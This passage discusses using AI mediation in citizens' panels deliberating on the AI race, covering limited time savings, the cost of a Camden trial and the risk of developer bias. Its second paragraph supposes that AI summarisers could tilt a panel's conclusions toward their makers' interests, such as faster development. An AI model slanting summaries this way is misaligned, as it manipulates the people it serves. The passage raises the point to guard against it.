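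AI mediation probably wouldn't save much time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In the illustrative timetable, software might save a few days of summarising and drafting, but the members would still need their weekends to deliberate. The technology may not be cheap, either. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million British trial of digital deliberation with two local councils. In Camden, 41 residents discussed social care online, and several would have preferred to see one another during the audio-only discussions.

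The companies that make these tools have an interest in how a panel answers questions about the AI race. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. A panel could have models from rival developers summarise the same discussion, then compare the results. This might expose one company's bias, but not a bias they all shared, such as one towards faster development. The members should therefore write and approve the final wording themselves, as the Swiss assembly did.
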